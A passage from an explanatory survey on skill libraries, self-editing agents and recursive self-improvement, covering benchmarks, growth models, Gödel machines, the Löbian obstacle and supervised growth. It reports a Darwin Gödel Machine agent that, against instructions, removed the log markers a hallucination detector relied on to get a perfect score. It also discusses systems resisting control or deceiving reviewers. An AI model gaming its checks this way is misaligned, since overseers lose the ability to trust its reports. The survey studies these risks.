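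Selm then tests the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the changes only if the score improves. It retires a skill when its utility drops below 0.05 or its confidence reaches zero. It puts the names of retired skills in a "graveyard" so that no new skill can use them, but the same advice can still return under another name.

This would remove the outdated `monthly_total`. If its utility is 0.5 and every task that uses it now fails, the score falls to 0.30, 0.18, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, so Selm retires it after five updates. But utility is a rough measure. All three skills the agent receives for a task get credit for the whole result, so a useless skill can score well if it usually appears alongside good ones, and a skill that is useful for very hard tasks can score badly. It was similarly difficult in PRODIGY to work out how much time each rule saved.

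Hu and colleagues compared Selm with human-written skills and with skills that a model wrote once and never revised. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6 without additional agent software. The SkillsBench row counts only tasks that passed every check.

| Benchmark | No skills | Written by people | Written once by a model | Selm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 31.5% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 50.7% |
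| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 45.3% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 56.8% |
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics) | 35.2% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

Skills that a model wrote once and did not revise were nearly as good as human-written ones, and Selm's revised libraries were much better than both. This seems to contradict the MUSE-Autoskill results, but the two studies used different kinds of human-written skills. Hu and colleagues compared Selm with one expert document for each benchmark, while Lin and colleagues compared MUSE-Autoskill with the 189 separate skills that come with the 75 SkillsBench tasks. Selm therefore beat general advice, which is easier to beat than task-specific instructions.

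Selm also used much more compute than the fixed skills because it learned from repeated attempts at training tasks and tested its changes on further ones. Other systems that learn from experience are a fairer comparison, though their compute budgets may also have differed. The best of them came within about two to four points of Selm on each of the four benchmarks. When the same model ran inside Claude Code, EvoSkill beat Selm on OfficeQA by 75.4% to 73.1%.

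Testing changes before accepting them was essential. In a separate set of runs on SpreadsheetBench, the full system scored 56.5%. When it accepted changes without testing them, it scored 42.5%, slightly below the model with no skills. It scored 50.4% without the graveyard and 49.2% when it ignored utility in choosing skills.

Adding skills was not enough to improve one library. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Selm started with five skills and solved 17.5% of the spreadsheet tasks used to test changes. It added five more, and the score stayed the same. In the next round it added two and voted four down, and the score rose to 30.0%. With the final library of 11 active skills, the model solved 36.4% of a new set of tasks, compared with 30.0% without skills.

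### How skills change on GitHub

To see how skills change outside experiments, Huang and colleagues collected them from public GitHub repositories active between September 2025 and April 2026. Just over a third of the skills had no substantive change after their creation. The main sample excludes these because it only includes skills with more than three commits (recorded sets of changes). It contains 84,200 skills from 7,776 repositories and 750,898 commits.

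Even in this sample, 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five changes after creation, while 4% had more than 20. Successive changes to the same skill usually came within a week of each other (83.1% of the time). Most of the frequently changed skills included scripts, documents or other files tied to a particular project, so they needed updating as the project changed.

To find out why skills change, the researchers studied 5,628 of the more active skills from better-known repositories. A language model labelled the reason for each change, and its labels matched human labels 84% of the time. About half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding missing knowledge or making it easier for an agent to find. About 18% adapted a skill to a change around it, such as a new file format or tool interface, as in the sales-file example.

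Another 13% of the changes simplified a skill or removed unnecessary material, which helps because long instructions take up space in the agent's prompt. Major reorganizations made up about 2%. Steps for checking results accounted for 4.7% of the changes to skill components, compared with 18.6% for the steps that carry out the task.

The study does not separate edits by people from edits by agents, so it cannot show how often agents revise their own skills. It also records what changed but not whether the skill worked better afterwards.

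## Does library learning count as recursive self-improvement?

An agent that revises its own skills and a searcher that stores its own programs both change how they will work on later tasks. Whether either is a recursive self-improver depends on the definition, and people define the term differently.

### A weak sense and a strong sense

In 1965, before the term "recursive self-improvement" existed, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term in writings of 2001 and 2008, used it to describe an AI rewriting its own way of thinking, so that each rewrite changes how the AI makes the next one.

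Schmidhuber came to the subject from machine learning. He calls it metalearning, or learning to learn, which aims to find better learning algorithms without human help. In the OOPS paper, he also uses "self-improvement" for something much smaller, a program that changes the token probabilities for the rest of its own code.

The term has since become looser. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or improvement that needs no people. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "full" recursive self-improvement means AI systems build their own successors entirely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI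 progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing, stayed constant, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Most of these uses are close to one of two senses. In the weak sense, a system's improvements help it produce more improvements. In the strong sense, the system redesigns the process that improves it, and the gains sustain themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its basic definition covers research groups in which people and AI systems work together, and it reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do most of the work of finding, testing and installing successive improvements. Each part of the strong sense can also occur without the other. A system could redesign its own improvement process and still stall, and AI research as a whole could accelerate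 without any single system rewriting itself.

### The argument that it counts, and four objections

The argument that library learning is recursive self-improvement, at least in the weak sense, has four premises:

1. The system makes a lasting change to itself.
2. The change affects how it finds later changes.
3. Later changes are better, or cheaper to find, because of it.
4. The loop can repeat.

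One objection is that a library may only store answers. Stored answers are a lasting change and can save much work, but they need not make the system better at improving itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives an example where the task is to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and each new task adds one bit to the end of the string. Starting from scratch, a string of n bits takes n + 1 steps. A system that remembers its last answer and its place in the string needs only two steps, however long the string is. Over 100 tasks it uses 200 steps instead of 5,150, but its hundredth update takes as many steps as its tenth.

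Sunehag uses the term "cumulative deepening" for cases where earlier work lets a system reach harder tasks than it could starting from nothing. His test for recursive self-improvement compares a system with its previous version. The newer version must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The older version must also have helped to produce the newer one, and the gain must recur over several generations. Most evidence about libraries doesn't meet this test because it compares systems with and without a library.

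Stored material can pass the test in principle. In another of Sunehag's examples, a program looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and keeps them all, so a later search can start from a group that an earlier search set aside. Each round of searching and sorting takes less work than the one before, and undoing the first division made in a round makes the next round take as much work as that round did. The program has stored a way of organizing the catalogue, which helps it organize the catalogue further.

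Library learning falls somewhere between these examples. New library entries are built from solved tasks, so a library that makes tasks quicker to solve also makes new entries arrive sooner. This satisfies the second premise. But each entry may not take less computation to find than the last, because the tasks usually get harder too.

A second objection is that the outer procedure stays fixed. OOPS never changes its rule for dividing time between continuations and fresh programs, and DreamCoder compresses its solutions the same way in every cycle. Sunehag's criterion allows for this, since a fixed program can run an improvement procedure that is itself stored as code and open to change. Because all software runs on something it doesn't change, it makes more sense to ask how much the fixed part limits the system. In OOPS, the fixed search procedure slows the search by at most a factor of about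 eight, while candidate programs can change the prior, and a better prior can speed up the search by a factor of thousands. The rule of freezing the first program that passes could limit the system more, because the factor-of-eight bound doesn't cover it.

People also supply the tasks and the tests. Schmidhuber picked the easier tasks that prepared OOPS for the Hanoi puzzle, so part of the improvement was due to him. The process is still recursive with people in the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats recursive improvement as a property of a whole research system, including its researchers, laboratories and computers, rather than of an isolated program. But if a person has to pick each task and write each test, the "self" in self-improvement refers to the person and the program together.

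Finally, the gains may level off. Sunehag shows that they must if the size of the improvement and the information supplied stay the same. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 steps and each new version can make an equally large one in fewer steps. The number of steps is a whole number and can't go below one, so it can fall at most 999 times. After that, the system has to make larger improvements or get more information from outside. A loop that stops after ten rounds still fits the weak sense of recursive self-improvement, but not the strong one.

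### Why repeated gains can fade, hold steady or grow

A short calculation shows how much depends on the way one gain leads to the next. Let S be the speed of a system and g the proportional gain from a change, and suppose that each gain is r times the one before:

S_(n+1) = S_n · (1 + g_n), where g_(n+1) = r · g_n.

If the first change makes the system 10% faster, the results are as follows:

| r | First four gains | Speed after 10 changes | Speed after 20 changes |
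|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.21 times the original | 1.21 times |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 1.2 | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% | 9.5 times | About 86,000 times |

Every change in the table is an improvement. Even when r is 0.5, the earlier changes may well help with the later ones, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding anything new.

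Burtsev's model separates these two forces. It has a reproduction number, comparable to the average number of people that one patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ · a / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in ability could raise the productivity of further research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and installation, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. In an invented example, one unit of progress could raise productivity by 30%, half of that benefit survives, and the next unit is 20% harder to achieve. Then R is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2, or 0.75, and an extra gain shrinks from one cycle to the next. If the whole benefit survived, R would be 1.5 and the extra gain would grow. A system could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing its changes, even if the changes it proposed were no better.

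Fast progress, such as a rising benchmark curve, is not evidence that R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers or researchers speeds everything up without changing R. R may also be above 1 with no visible acceleration yet, because each gain has to pass through a full development cycle before it can help with the next.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a system that rewrites itself will probably either stall or take off, because steady progress requires the two forces to balance almost exactly. His argument would be persuasive if R stayed constant, but R probably changes. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as a line of research approaches its limits, until someone finds a new approach, so a period of growing gains can end on its own.

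Library learning can soon reach its limits. If the set of tasks doesn't change, each new function captures some of the structure that the solutions share, until nothing worth extracting is left. SOAR, which trains a language model on its own programs, also gained less in later rounds.

Bottlenecks can have the same effect. Suppose each cycle has an hour of searching and an hour of testing, and the library speeds up only the search. A cycle will still take at least an hour, however good the library gets. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case in AI research, where AI improves one algorithm but not another that is equally necessary. They expect this to produce growth spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the resources used.

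### Libraries against the four premises

OOPS makes a lasting change whenever it freezes a program. The best evidence that it has improved its own search is `c3 dec boostq`, the first three tokens of the Hanoi solver. The boost lasts only while the program containing it runs, but that program is frozen, so later programs can run those tokens again.

Schmidhuber calculated that the boost made the solver about a thousand times easier to find, which supports the third premise for this one step. The experiment doesn't show a second step. Once OOPS had the solver, it needed no further search for the remaining Hanoi tasks, so the solver was never used to find another improvement. A series of improvements would need a program that boosts the search for a better booster, which then boosts the search for the next one. OOPS allows this, but nobody has shown that it happens.

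DreamCoder has a better claim to being a loop, because its library and network help it find the solutions from which it extracts new functions. Its list-sorting program, built on a chain of learned functions, is good evidence that earlier functions made later ones possible. There is less evidence that the process became more efficient from one cycle to the next, because the experiments removed the library or the network and did not compare successive cycles. The compression method also benefits from what DreamCoder learns only by receiving shorter programs.

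In a skill library, the link between one change and the next is often weaker. A skill for handling date ranges helps an agent with spreadsheets, but it doesn't help the agent write a better skill for something else. Skills do help indirectly, because an agent such as MUSE-Autoskill writes new skills from its successful runs, and an agent that succeeds more often has more runs to use. The experiments with MUSE-Autoskill and Selm did not measure whether later skills got better for this reason. A skill for writing or testing other skills would link changes more closely, since the agent would use it every time it changed its library.

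### Programs that edit their own code

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried the most direct version of the idea with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). They started with a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the later improvers did better than the original, including on kinds of task not used in the scoring. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse on average. This suggests that the same loop can make the improver better or worse depending on the language model it uses. Zelikman and colleagues did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

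Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to complete coding agents. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test, and works in rounds:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
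2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and if it can still edit code it attempts more. The most promising agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, attempt 200.
5. Agents that still work go into the archive, including many that score lower than their parents.

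The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. Among other things, the system had learned to view and edit single lines, make several attempts at a problem, and have a language model choose the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all the improvement came from the code around it.

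The experiment includes a baseline that most library studies lack, in which the original agent made every change, so the coding agents could improve but the editor could not. Its gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. The improved agents were evidently better at making further improvements, which is what the third premise requires. A second baseline kept no archive and always continued from the latest working agent. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made the following ones harder.

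Zhang and colleagues assume, plausibly, that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at editing itself, but the scores don't measure self-editing separately. The comparison with the fixed editor shows an advantage built up over the whole run, whereas Sunehag's test would require comparing each agent with its own parent. Some of the new features, such as making several attempts, also raise the score by using more computation on each task.

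Selection probably also inflated the scores. The best agent reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score may be too high for the same reason, since it comes from tasks used in selecting the agents. But the improvement did not come only from fitting the tests. The agent that developed on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

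Zhang and colleagues separately asked the system to reduce hallucinations in which an agent falsely claims to have used a tool, for instance to run tests. The detector looked for markers that the agent's code wrote to the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, and the detector then found nothing wrong. The loop had worked as designed and produced an agent that was better by the only measure it had. The argument from the four premises has the same gap between scoring better and being better, because "better" in the third premise can only mean better according to some test.

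Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change the archive or the rule for picking parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its line of descendants is instead of by its own score. Its designers argue that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, which casts doubt on the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable. This answers much of the objection about a fixed outer procedure, although people still provide the tasks and the computing.

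| System | Lasting change | Link to later changes | Evidence that later changes are better | Repetition shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOPS | Frozen programs, with any boosts they contain | Later programs can call, copy or learn from them | One calculated speed-up of about 1,000 | One step |
| DreamCoder | Functions and a trained network | Easier solutions supply new functions | Later functions call earlier ones | About 20 cycles |
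| Skill libraries | Instructions and scripts | Mostly through more successful runs | Not measured for MUSE-Autoskill or Selm | Several rounds of revision in Selm |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Each agent edits its own code to make the next | Better results than with a fixed editor | 80 rounds |

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has the best claim to recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, and DreamCoder has a reasonable one. OOPS shows that a single step of self-improvement is possible. None of them comes close to the strong sense, because all work on tasks that people chose and none has shown self-sustaining gains.

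### How strong the feedback is in AI research

AI companies now use coding agents in the research that produces their next models, which is a feedback loop on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, must come to more than 1:

1. **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
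2. **The effect of AI on research**, or how much research effort effectively grows when AI models become more capable.
3. **The effect of algorithms on AI**, or how much more capable the models become when algorithms improve. They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate it at about 6.5.

The second quantity is the least certain, so they work out how large it would have to be. It would have to be 1/6.5, which means one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

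The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers attributed to AI rose from close to nothing to a factor of four, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the condition would have required roughly a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true feedback may be even weaker.

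But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. There are no data to settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

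They also cite contrary evidence from METR, which had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model and compared the cost with that of human work on the same problem. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they are what one would expect if the agents were quickly using up the easy improvements, as a library learner does with a fixed set of tasks.

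An acceleration could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it most likely to start with work that a computer can easily check, such as making code faster, and it might not spread to work that is harder to judge. This restriction already applies to library learners, because they can store a program as a solution only if some test can show that it works.

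## What can be guaranteed when a system changes itself step by step

Incremental self-modification is a series of small, lasting changes that a system makes to its own code, library or search. Library learners, agents that revise their skills, and programs that edit their own code all work this way. Each system needs a rule for accepting changes, and that rule determines which conclusions about the changed system are safe.

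| Accept a change if | What acceptance ensures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the tests of past tasks | The system still solves those tasks | Inputs that no test covers |
| Reward has risen since the change | The system has done better so far | Rare or later losses, and harm that doesn't lower the reward |
| The system proves that the change is worthwhile | It is worthwhile by the given goal, if the axioms are true | False axioms, badly chosen goals, and good changes that have no proof |
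| Outside reviewers approve it | It met their standards when they examined it | Whatever they overlooked or had no time to examine |

### Tests of past tasks

OOPS guarantees that a solved task stays solved, but not that the same code will work on other inputs.

Suppose a system stores a routine for sorting numbers. The routine takes the first number in the list, sorts the smaller numbers and puts them before it, then sorts the larger numbers and puts them after it. But it drops any repeat of that first number, which is neither smaller nor larger, so 2, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2. If no test list contains a repeated number, the routine passes every test and the system freezes it.

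This can happen even with many tests. If each test list has five numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, only about 1% of lists contain a repeat. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 test lists contains one. Later the system may use the same routine on lists of five customer ratings from 1 to 5. If all ratings are equally likely, about 96% of those lists contain a repeat.

Later programs that use the sorting routine inherit its fault of dropping repeats. For example, a program might find the middle value of a list by sorting the list and taking the number in the middle. Given 1, 2, 9, 9, 9, the routine produces 1, 2, 9, so the program returns 2 instead of 9. Another program might even depend on the fault. The shortest way to count the different numbers in a list may be to sort the list and count what is left, and correcting the routine would break a program that does this.

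OOPS cannot correct the stored routine. If a later task includes repeated numbers, OOPS can freeze a better routine, but the program for the middle value will still call the old one, as `quarterly_report` did. Nothing prompts OOPS to replace that program until a new task exposes the error.

Fixed tests also become less informative as a system improves. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls in agents that edit their own code once they have learned everything a fixed test suite can distinguish. From then on, a sound change and a faulty one may get the same score.

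### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Suppose an accounting system checks for duplicate invoices when it imports them and again before it pays them. One change removes the first check to save time, and another removes the second. Either change is harmless by itself, but if the system tests each one separately on the original version and then installs both, it will pay some invoices twice. Testing the second change after installing the first would reveal the problem if the tests include a duplicate invoice. COMPOSER took a similar precaution by collecting new statistics each time it adopted a rule.

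Small losses can add up. If a system tolerates a relative drop in accuracy of 0.5% per change, 50 changes can reduce accuracy to 78% of its original level. Comparing each new version with the original, as well as with the version before it, would prevent this. Undetected faults also accumulate. If each change independently has a 1% chance of introducing one, 100 changes have a 63% chance of introducing at least one.

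Some combinations of skills are harmful even though every skill works correctly. An agent might have one skill that reads customer records and another that emails files to outside partners, and it could use the two together to send customer records to outsiders. Testing each skill separately cannot reveal this because neither has a fault. Testing every combination is impractical, since a library of 1,000 skills has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A rule for whole tasks, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company, is more practical because it applies to any combination of skills.

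### A record of long-run reward

The success-story algorithm keeps only changes that have been followed by a higher rate of reward. Unlike a test run when a change is made, it can take later effects into account, but only those that have appeared by the time it evaluates the change.

Suppose a change adds one unit of reward per task, but once in 10,000 tasks it causes a loss of 50,000 units. On average, the change lowers the reward by four units per task. Yet there is about a 90% chance that no such loss occurs in the first 1,000 tasks, and until one does, the change looks beneficial in the record of rewards. That record also doesn't show any harm that doesn't lower the reward, such as damage to people whose interests the reward doesn't account for.

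### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

In principle, a proof could rule out such a loss before it happens. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial software has two parts that share the computer's time, one that acts in the environment and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the costs and rewards, and the utility function, which defines the machine's goal. The utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

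The machine works as follows:

1. The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them much as Levin's search does.
2. These programs can add only axioms, valid conclusions from earlier lines, and observations of the machine's own state. An invalid step therefore cannot enter a proof.
3. A program can also propose a rewrite of the machine's software.
4. If the program proves that making this rewrite at a particular time has higher utility than continuing without it, the machine makes the rewrite.

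The statement that the program must prove has the form

u(rewrite at time t) > u(continue at time t),

where u is the utility function. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function itself. It cannot change a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, so it doesn't need to calculate either exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Proving that this rewrite is worthwhile may be easy if installing it takes a negligible fraction of the machine's life. He also expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than complete ones.

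His optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The utility of waiting includes the chance of finding something better. Suppose a rewrite is worth 100. If the machine waits, it has an even chance of soon finding a rewrite worth 160, and otherwise it keeps software worth 50. Waiting is then worth 105 on average, so the machine cannot prove that it should make the first rewrite. If the better rewrite were worth only 140, waiting would be worth 95, and the machine should make the first rewrite.

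Schmidhuber calls such rewrites "globally optimal", but the theorem compares them only with continuing the current search. A much better program may therefore exist that the searcher would never find.

The guarantee also covers later changes. The utility of a rewrite depends on everything the rewritten machine will do, including how it will rewrite itself again. If a rewrite would lead to destructive changes later, the resulting losses lower its utility. This goes much further than OOPS's guarantee.

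### What the proof takes for granted

Consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the axioms state that no list contains a repeated number. The machine could then prove that it should replace a correct sorting routine with a faster one that fails on lists with repeats. The proof would be valid, but the machine would sort those lists incorrectly. Inconsistent axioms would be worse, because every statement follows from them, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to describe uncertainty with probabilities, but someone has to choose those probabilities or the assumptions behind them.

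The theorem also holds for any utility function the designers can write down, including a bad one. The machine may change its utility function only if the change scores higher under the existing one. This prevents it from adopting a bogus goal with easy rewards. For the same reason, it won't correct a mistake in its original goal unless the correction scores higher under that goal.

Two of Schmidhuber's examples show how much the machine's behavior depends on its goal. If the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. A machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. The proof would account for other people's need for those resources only if the utility function did.

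In a paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agents in general. They find that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function instead could gain by switching to a goal that is easy to achieve. The Gödel machine meets both conditions. But "harmless" here means harmless to the agent's present goal, which may itself be unsafe.

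The machine must also reject good changes that it cannot prove to be good. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof, people cannot do much about it either. This seems too strong, because people often adopt changes that have worked in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes its system of self-editing agents as only an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

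### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proof faces a further difficulty in building a successor that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself.

Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because a better successor will think of actions that the machine has not. It therefore needs a general argument:

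1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The machine cannot prove the second step in T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. This holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic. If T could prove the second step for every statement, it could do so for the false statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the machine cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

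A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T1 be a basic theory T0 with an added axiom that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. A machine that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After 100 generations, the chain reaches T0 and ends. Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

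Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One of them, parametric polymorphism, adds a number to the theory without specifying its value. Each agent relies on its successor's proofs only for a number one smaller, but every generation can use the same theory because the value is unspecified. They considered this only a partial solution and left open how agents that reason with probabilities should judge changes to themselves.

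Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares warned in 2014 that trusting successors too easily is also dangerous. Suppose each version of an agent may leave an important task to the next. If every version trusts that the next will get the task done, they can all put it off forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and a solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid it too.

Another approach is to give up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. A reasoner that uses it can come to trust its own future probabilities without being blocked by Löb's theorem. The method's guarantees concern the long run, though, so they do little to establish whether a particular change is safe today.

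The Gödel machine may avoid the obstacle in simple cases because it only compares making a rewrite with not making it. If a rewrite speeds up one subroutine and changes nothing else, the machine will rely on the same kind of proof either way. It may then be able to prove that the faster version is better without first proving that its proofs are reliable. This is less likely to work when a rewrite gives the new version abilities the old one lacks. Schmidhuber's paper, last revised in 2006, does not discuss Löb's theorem.

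### The case for growing a system under supervision

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, argue that proof is the wrong foundation for a system that changes itself in the real world. They mention the Löbian obstacle, but their main objection is that a proof depends on assumptions about the environment, which are always incomplete and partly wrong when the environment is complex. The proof guarantees nothing in situations the designers did not foresee. They also object that finding a provably good change requires either remarkable foresight in choosing the axioms or a search that takes too much computation to be practical. They point out that most research examines whether a given change is safe and ignores how the system would find it.

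Their alternative is experience-based AI, in which changes are small, tentative and reversible. The system stores its knowledge in small pieces called granules, which it can use to predict what will happen and to find ways to bring it about. Suppose the system notices that a gate opened after someone pulled a lever. It can add a granule for this pattern with very low confidence, so at first it may use the granule only to make predictions. Each time someone pulls the lever, the system checks whether the gate opens. If the predictions keep proving right, its confidence in the granule rises, and it may use the granule to open the gate itself. If they prove wrong, the system eventually deletes the granule, which may never have affected its behaviour.

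Before the system commits to a goal of its own, it simulates the consequences and checks whether they conflict with its requirements, the goals and constraints that people have given it. People can revise these requirements while the system is running. This is useful only if the system cannot modify the part of itself that turns requirements into goals.

People also test the system regularly as it grows, and decide after each test whether to use it, teach it more or discard it. Steunebrink and colleagues want these tests to include tasks that the system can complete only by coming close to breaking a constraint. The first such tests should take place where failure would do little harm. The system should also recognize when conditions are becoming too difficult, and report that it is less confident of meeting its requirements.

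This approach has an important advantage over the Gödel machine, because reviewers can correct a badly chosen goal. Steunebrink and colleagues say designers are not wise enough to specify a flawless goal in advance. In his slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), Steunebrink calls it "wrong and unsafe" to require that a system's full new version be verifiably safe whenever the system modifies its own algorithms. He wants designers to concentrate on teaching the system how its actions could violate ethical constraints.

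But a record of successful predictions, like any other set of tests, can miss faults in cases it doesn't cover. A granule that described the faulty sorting routine would get high confidence if it were tested only on lists without repeats. Small changes can also have large effects, since removing a single permission check can expose a whole database. And granules that are harmless separately may cause harm together. Steunebrink and colleagues mention an existing system, AERA, as a proof of concept, but their paper describes a design and a research programme and reports no experiments on safety.

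Steunebrink and his coauthors argue that adding granules is safe even without proof. Their argument that the system can keep improving itself assumes that the world has regular patterns and is "not too deceptive and adversarial". They expect a teacher and guardian to protect the system while it is young. The tests must also finish before the system becomes powerful enough to resist control or capable of deceiving its reviewers, a point that Steunebrink's slides call the "deadline of control". He thinks that after this deadline, a system much more powerful than people can be controlled only by itself, so its values must already be stable. Neither the paper nor the slides explain how reviewers would know that the deadline was close.

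Developers may also face pressure to let systems change the parts that reviewers need to keep fixed. Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, hand-made procedures for self-improvement limit how fast a system can improve. If they are right, keeping the procedure fixed for safety will slow the system's improvement.

### Does frozen memory make a system safer?

Freezing makes outside review easier. The store keeps every program the system has accepted, and none of them change, so reviewers only have to read the new items after each task. If something goes wrong later, they can examine the exact code the system was using at the time.

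Freezing also lets an operator return the system to an earlier state. OOPS only adds code to the end of its store, so an operator who has recorded a_frozen and a_last after each task can restore the exact system that existed after any given task by deleting everything stored after that task and resetting both addresses. To do this with a neural network, an operator needs a complete saved copy of the old weights.

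However, if item 40 in a store of 200 turns out to be faulty, returning to the state before it also removes the 160 later items, many of which may have nothing to do with it. Hiding the faulty item from future searches but keeping its code, as Forgetgol does with the programs it forgets, would preserve the later items. It would also stop the fault from spreading to new programs, although existing programs that use the item would still be affected. Deleting only the faulty item and the programs that call it is harder in OOPS, because a program can calculate which stored item to call while it runs, so its text may not show which items it depends on.

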